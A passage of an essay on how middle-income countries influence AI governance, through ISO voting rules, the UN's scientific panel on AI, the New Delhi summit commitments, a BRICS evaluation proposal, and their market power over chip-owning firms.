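Engineers write the technical standards for AI in SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Okolo and Raji list the OECD and UNESCO under standards bodies, but neither runs this committee. SC 42 wrote the standard that many companies now use to show that they manage AI responsibly. Countries join through their national standards bodies, either as participating members, who are expected to vote, or as observers,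 who mainly follow the work and comment.

China and India are participating members. The American standards institute runs the secretariat, and a Chinese expert has led the working group on computational methods. This gives China a leadership role that few other middle-income countries can match. China also has far more companies than those countries do that are willing to pay their engineers to attend.

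ISO's voting rules give weight to technical expertise, because a vote against a draft standard counts only if it comes with technical reasons. Abstentions don't count either. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against.

Suppose that 30 participating members vote, 22 for a draft and eight against. The eight votes against are 26.7% of the total, which is enough to block the draft. If three of the eight members give no technical reasons for objecting, the committee discards their votes. The opposition then falls to five of 27, or 18.5%, and the draft passes. A standards bureau in a small country could find an engineer for one such vote by asking a local university. Following a standard through several years of drafts is much harder, because the work is unpaid and somebody has to cover the engineer's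 salary and travel.

Okolo and Raji propose that developing countries form working groups on how AI standards apply where internet connections are poor. This would suit countries that each have a few specialists. A standard that assumes a constant connection to a data centre could make a clinic in rural Kenya look non-compliant for reasons unrelated to safety. Engineers who work with such clinics are most likely to notice this problem.

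### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, which suits developing countries much better than the OECD does. On 26 August 2025, the Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss AI policy and hear the panel's findings. Neither can make binding rules. An expert body that advised the Secretary-General had proposed both in 2024, and Costa Rica and Spain led the drafting.

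According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call that ran from late September to the end of October 2025. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, or about one in 65. He had to weigh expertise, discipline, gender and geography, include people from developing countries, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. Around fifty UN members probably had no applicants, so the right to nominate was of little use to them.

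The Assembly usually approves such lists without a vote, but the United States asked for one and called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 states didn't vote. Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to the Group of 77, so the bloc wasn't completely united.

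The United States, home to the leading AI companies, could not stop the panel from starting work. At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. One of the panel's two most prominent posts therefore went to someone from a middle-income country. Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, is not a computing expert but has worked for years on online disinformation, a familiar problem in the Philippines.

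### Nationality and workplace

No nationality may have more than two members on the panel, or 5% of the seats. This limit leaves more seats for countries with few researchers and fewer for those with many. The United States publishes 21% of AI safety research by the Emerging Technology Observatory's count, but it has the same limit as Tunisia. China and India together have about 35% of the world's people and can hold at most 10% of the seats.

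The limit doesn't apply to the country where a member works. A Nigerian professor at a Canadian university counts as Nigerian, so a panel made up largely of such people would look much more representative by nationality than by the country where they work. The United Nations describes the 40 members by region and gender (19 women and 21 men) and says they come from universities, companies and civil society, but it doesn't give totals by workplace or national income.

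Counting members by nationality and by workplace would both be useful. A scientist's nationality may affect which harms they think to look for. Where they work affects whether ministries in their home country can ask them for help, whether students there learn from them and whether the appointment strengthens an institution there. China's two members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, work in China. Indian officials can consult Balaraman Ravindran, a member who heads the responsible AI centre in Madras. A country benefits less if its only member lives abroad, just as India benefits less from Indian authors on the climate panel who work in other countries.

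### What the Group of 77 wanted from the panel

A bloc with many votes and few specialists has good reason to want governments to guide such a panel and choose its members, while countries with many scientists have more to gain from a panel independent of governments. The February debate partly followed this division. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The European Union and Britain put more weight on independence and scientific rigour.

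Governments have some influence over who sits on the panel but very little over what it concludes. They can nominate candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members and can hear from the panel up to twice a year. But members serve in a personal capacity, the UN secretariat doesn't direct their scientific work, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings.

Developing countries lose some influence because the AI panel is independent of governments. On the climate panel, Kenya can delay approval of a sentence in the summary even though it has few climate scientists. It can't do that on the AI panel, so it needs a persuasive member or published research that the members find useful. Independence also protects small countries from larger ones that would like to remove an awkward finding. Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert whom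 Russia had nominated, and more government control would have made such worries worse.

Developing countries obtained the panel and its membership rules mostly through votes and diplomacy. The expert body that proposed the panel also mattered, but it worked for the Secretary-General and drew on people from many countries, so its role isn't evidence that a research institute in Kenya or Brazil changed the text. Several groups of states wanted geographical balance, so crediting the Group of 77 with a particular phrase would require comparing the successive drafts and finding out who asked for each change.

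The bloc does less well when a text needs everyone's agreement, because a few rich states can block it. The December 2025 negotiations on digital policy, for example, ended close to what the European Union preferred. Developing countries can easily win a vote, but the states that lose may ignore the result.

### The July report and the Geneva dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The report's central warning is that current safeguards can't keep up with the growth in AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate well but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for conclusive proof.

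The panel arranged its findings under seven headings:

- the science of AI and where it is going
- uses in science, health, education and farming
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Research capacity in developing countries is not one of the seven headings, though China had asked for capacity-building to be a core issue. It is relevant to several of them, especially the last, and the panel can return to it in later reports or in a shorter brief. Military AI is outside the panel's remit, so the countries most worried about autonomous weapons have to raise them elsewhere.

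Delegations had five days to read the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI before they met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue. The panel published the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. A ministry in Mexico or Egypt without staff who could read a long technical report in either language in that time had to rely on the summary. An embassy with one person covering all digital policy would have struggled to read the full text in any language. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, which gives governments time to have a local university read the first report and prepare questions.

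The panel synthesises existing research, so it can only assess what people have studied. If nobody has published a study of how AI affects court decisions in Indonesia, an Indonesian member can only point out the gap. Publications by researchers in Africa and Latin America make up only a few per cent of work labelled AI safety, so even a panel with perfect geographical balance would mostly read American, European and Chinese studies.

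This gives local researchers a fairly direct way to have influence. The tests that found weaker refusals in West African languages are cheap to run, published in English and easy for a panel to cite. Readers will also be able to measure this influence in each annual report by counting the references that have an author working in a middle-income country and, more importantly, by checking whether any conclusion would be different without those references.

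### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi produced a declaration by governments and a separate set of promises by companies. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN farming fund as endorsers of the declaration. The list includes China, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the United States, but not South Africa or Nigeria. It seems to have grown after the summit, since Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations.

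India's influence as host is clear in the declaration. Its officials arranged the summit around seven themes they called "chakras", and the declaration opens with wider access to AI resources and covers security later. But the short text uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the governments mostly "take note" of projects without promising to pay for them. The United States and Britain endorsed this declaration after refusing to sign the one at the Paris summit a year earlier, which suggests that it required little of them.

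The companies' promises are more specific. On 19 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of joint promises by leading AI companies and Indian developers, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). The companies agreed to publish anonymised, combined data on how people use their systems (Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026)) and to strengthen tests of their models in more languages and cultural settings.

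The usage data is meant to help governments study jobs, skills and productivity. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian ministry's hope that it will help them "craft informed strategies". It could, for example, help an economist in Bangalore find out whether call centres are handing their work to chatbots. But its usefulness depends on how finely the companies decide to divide it, because a single figure for all of India would hide the difference between a software firm in Bangalore and a village school.

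The summit produced new text, but it is doubtful how much it changed what the companies did. Anthropic had already begun publishing data on how its models were used in early 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT's users that September. In November 2025 OpenAI also published a benchmark of questions about Indian languages and culture. The summit turned things that some companies already did into a promise that more of them shared. That could still be useful, because officials and journalists can hold a company to a public promise, and because it gives companies that had done nothing a first step.

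Local research may have helped shape the companies' promise on languages. By February 2026 researchers in India had found that models' safeguards were weak in mixed Hindi and English, and the safety institutes had tested models in Telugu, so Indian officials could ask for something definite. But any government of a country with so many languages would want models that work in them, and none of the accounts of the summit connects the promise to a particular study. Research is therefore at most a plausible explanation for what the companies promised. India's role as host and the size of its market are enough to explain why they agreed.

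Kenya would find this route hard to copy. It also has language researchers, but an AI company loses little by disappointing its government. Kenya could still benefit if AI companies include Swahili in their tests. Researchers there could check whether the companies do, and the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI could do similar checks across several countries.

### Ramaphosa's proposal to BRICS

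BRICS, a group of governments named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has since admitted others, including Indonesia, Egypt and Ethiopia. Its leaders met in New Delhi in September 2026. In a speech on 13 September, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed that BRICS create an international mechanism for "the independent scientific evaluation of artificial intelligence", according to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

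Ramaphosa wanted it to be accompanied by principles for meaningful human control, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that get stronger as AI systems become more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. He was more detailed than most heads of government have been on the subject, and he combined concerns about frontier models with developing countries' usual demand for resources. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) quotes the proposal in the same words.

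The leaders had adopted their joint declaration the day before, according to SAnews' *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026), so the speech could not have changed it. Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) reports that the leaders called for wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, cooperation on risks, and fair payment for people whose work trains AI models. The article doesn't mention any mechanism to evaluate models.

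Much of that wording was months old. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that BRICS ministers made similar points about safe and accessible AI in May. The leaders also committed to carrying out a statement on AI governance from their 2025 summit in Brazil. D'Auria, writing for the summit's Brazilian organisers, summarises the statement's main principle as every country's right to benefit from AI, develop it and use it. A government that wanted the September declaration to include an evaluation body would have had to persuade the other members' officials by about the spring.

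South Africa has shown that it can do this. The same declaration takes note of its proposal, with Brazil, for an international panel on inequality. A committee of experts led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz had recommended that panel to South Africa's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in November 2025, so diplomats had a detailed plan and ten months to promote it. The AI proposal has no comparable public report behind it. Someone would have to specify which models the mechanism would test, who would pay, and what would happen if a developer refused.

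In the speech, Ramaphosa cited warnings from the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, and named Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as someone who wants formal outside checks on AI companies. Quoting the companies was sensible because they can hardly dismiss their own warnings, but the expertise he drew on was American. The University of Cape Town's AI safety hub had been open for a year and would be an obvious place to ask for a detailed design.

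Developing countries could also influence AI rules through the science academies of the BRICS countries. The academies' joint statement for 2026 is about AI, and in it they complain that AI capability is concentrated in a few countries and firms (BRICS Science Academies, 2026). The statement is mainly about using AI for development, but the academies could appoint a small group to draft rules for testing, and their governments would find it hard to call that group foreign.

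A BRICS mechanism would have the advantage of including China, which builds frontier models and isn't in the international network of safety institutes. If Chinese companies gave it early access to their models, researchers in Brazil and South Africa could learn things about them that their British and American counterparts cannot. But BRICS works by consensus, so China could block any test it disliked. China is next in line to chair the group, so its attitude will matter a good deal in 2027.

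So far the proposal has not changed any text, and neither votes nor research helped it much. South Africa's membership gave the president a platform to present it. It is too early to call the idea a failure, since the Brazilian climate proposal of 1997 also began as an outline that others could have ignored, but that proposal reached negotiators while they were still drafting.

### Whether chips and models decide the rules anyway

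A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that it hardly matters, because whoever controls the most advanced chips and models sets the rules that count. American and Chinese firms run most of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. A handful of companies decide what their models refuse, who may test them before release and which countries get access. The US government can allow or restrict chip exports without consulting countries such as Kenya. Researchers elsewhere may write excellent studies, but the companies can choose which parts to use.

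Some people who work on these rules largely agree. At a session in New Delhi, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states can't dictate the rules for AI systems built elsewhere (Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026)). Singapore has more money and expertise than almost any middle-income country of its size. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, went further and argued that even private investors have little influence over the leading companies, which can easily replace anyone's money. If he is right, a paper from Johannesburg is unlikely to influence these companies more than their investors do.

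India's behaviour also fits this view. While hosting a summit on wider access to AI, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chips and other supplies for the industry. Fortune took this as a sign of much warmer relations with Washington. India wouldn't have needed to join if it had expected UN resolutions to secure its supply of processors.

A few companies and two governments now decide the most important rules for frontier models, such as when a company must stop a training run. A middle-income country other than China can argue for a limit but can't impose one, and better research alone would not change that.

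This view is much weaker for rules on how companies may sell and use AI. The European Union has no lead in chips or models, yet foreign developers adapt their products to its AI Act because they want its customers. Exporters of genetically modified seeds likewise owned the technology but had to follow importing countries' rules. Such influence depends more on a country's market than on its research, so India and Brazil stand to gain far more from it than Kenya. Small states can gain some of this influence by acting together. Eileen Donahoe, a former American envoy for digital freedom, argued at the session in New Delhi that middle powers and Global Majority countries can pool their resources and use their markets to influence AI safety.

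A market gives a government the power to make demands, but officials still have to know what to demand. India got the companies to make a promise about testing models in more languages, rather than a vague one to respect its culture, so outsiders can at least ask each company which languages it has tested. Teo made a related point about aviation, where regulators decide how far apart aircraft must be on a runway only after research, tests and simulations. Governments have to do the same kind of work on AI before they can write a rule that is strict enough to protect people and still possible to follow.

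Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the same meeting that standards have no effect without an agency able to enforce them. Malaysia, an upper-middle-income country, used its 2025 chairmanship of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to set up a regional AI safety network, and Deo wants lasting institutions to support it. If Malaysia and Indonesia both required hospitals to buy only chatbots that had passed a test in Malay or Indonesian, a developer in California would have a commercial reason to pass it, regardless of who made the chips.
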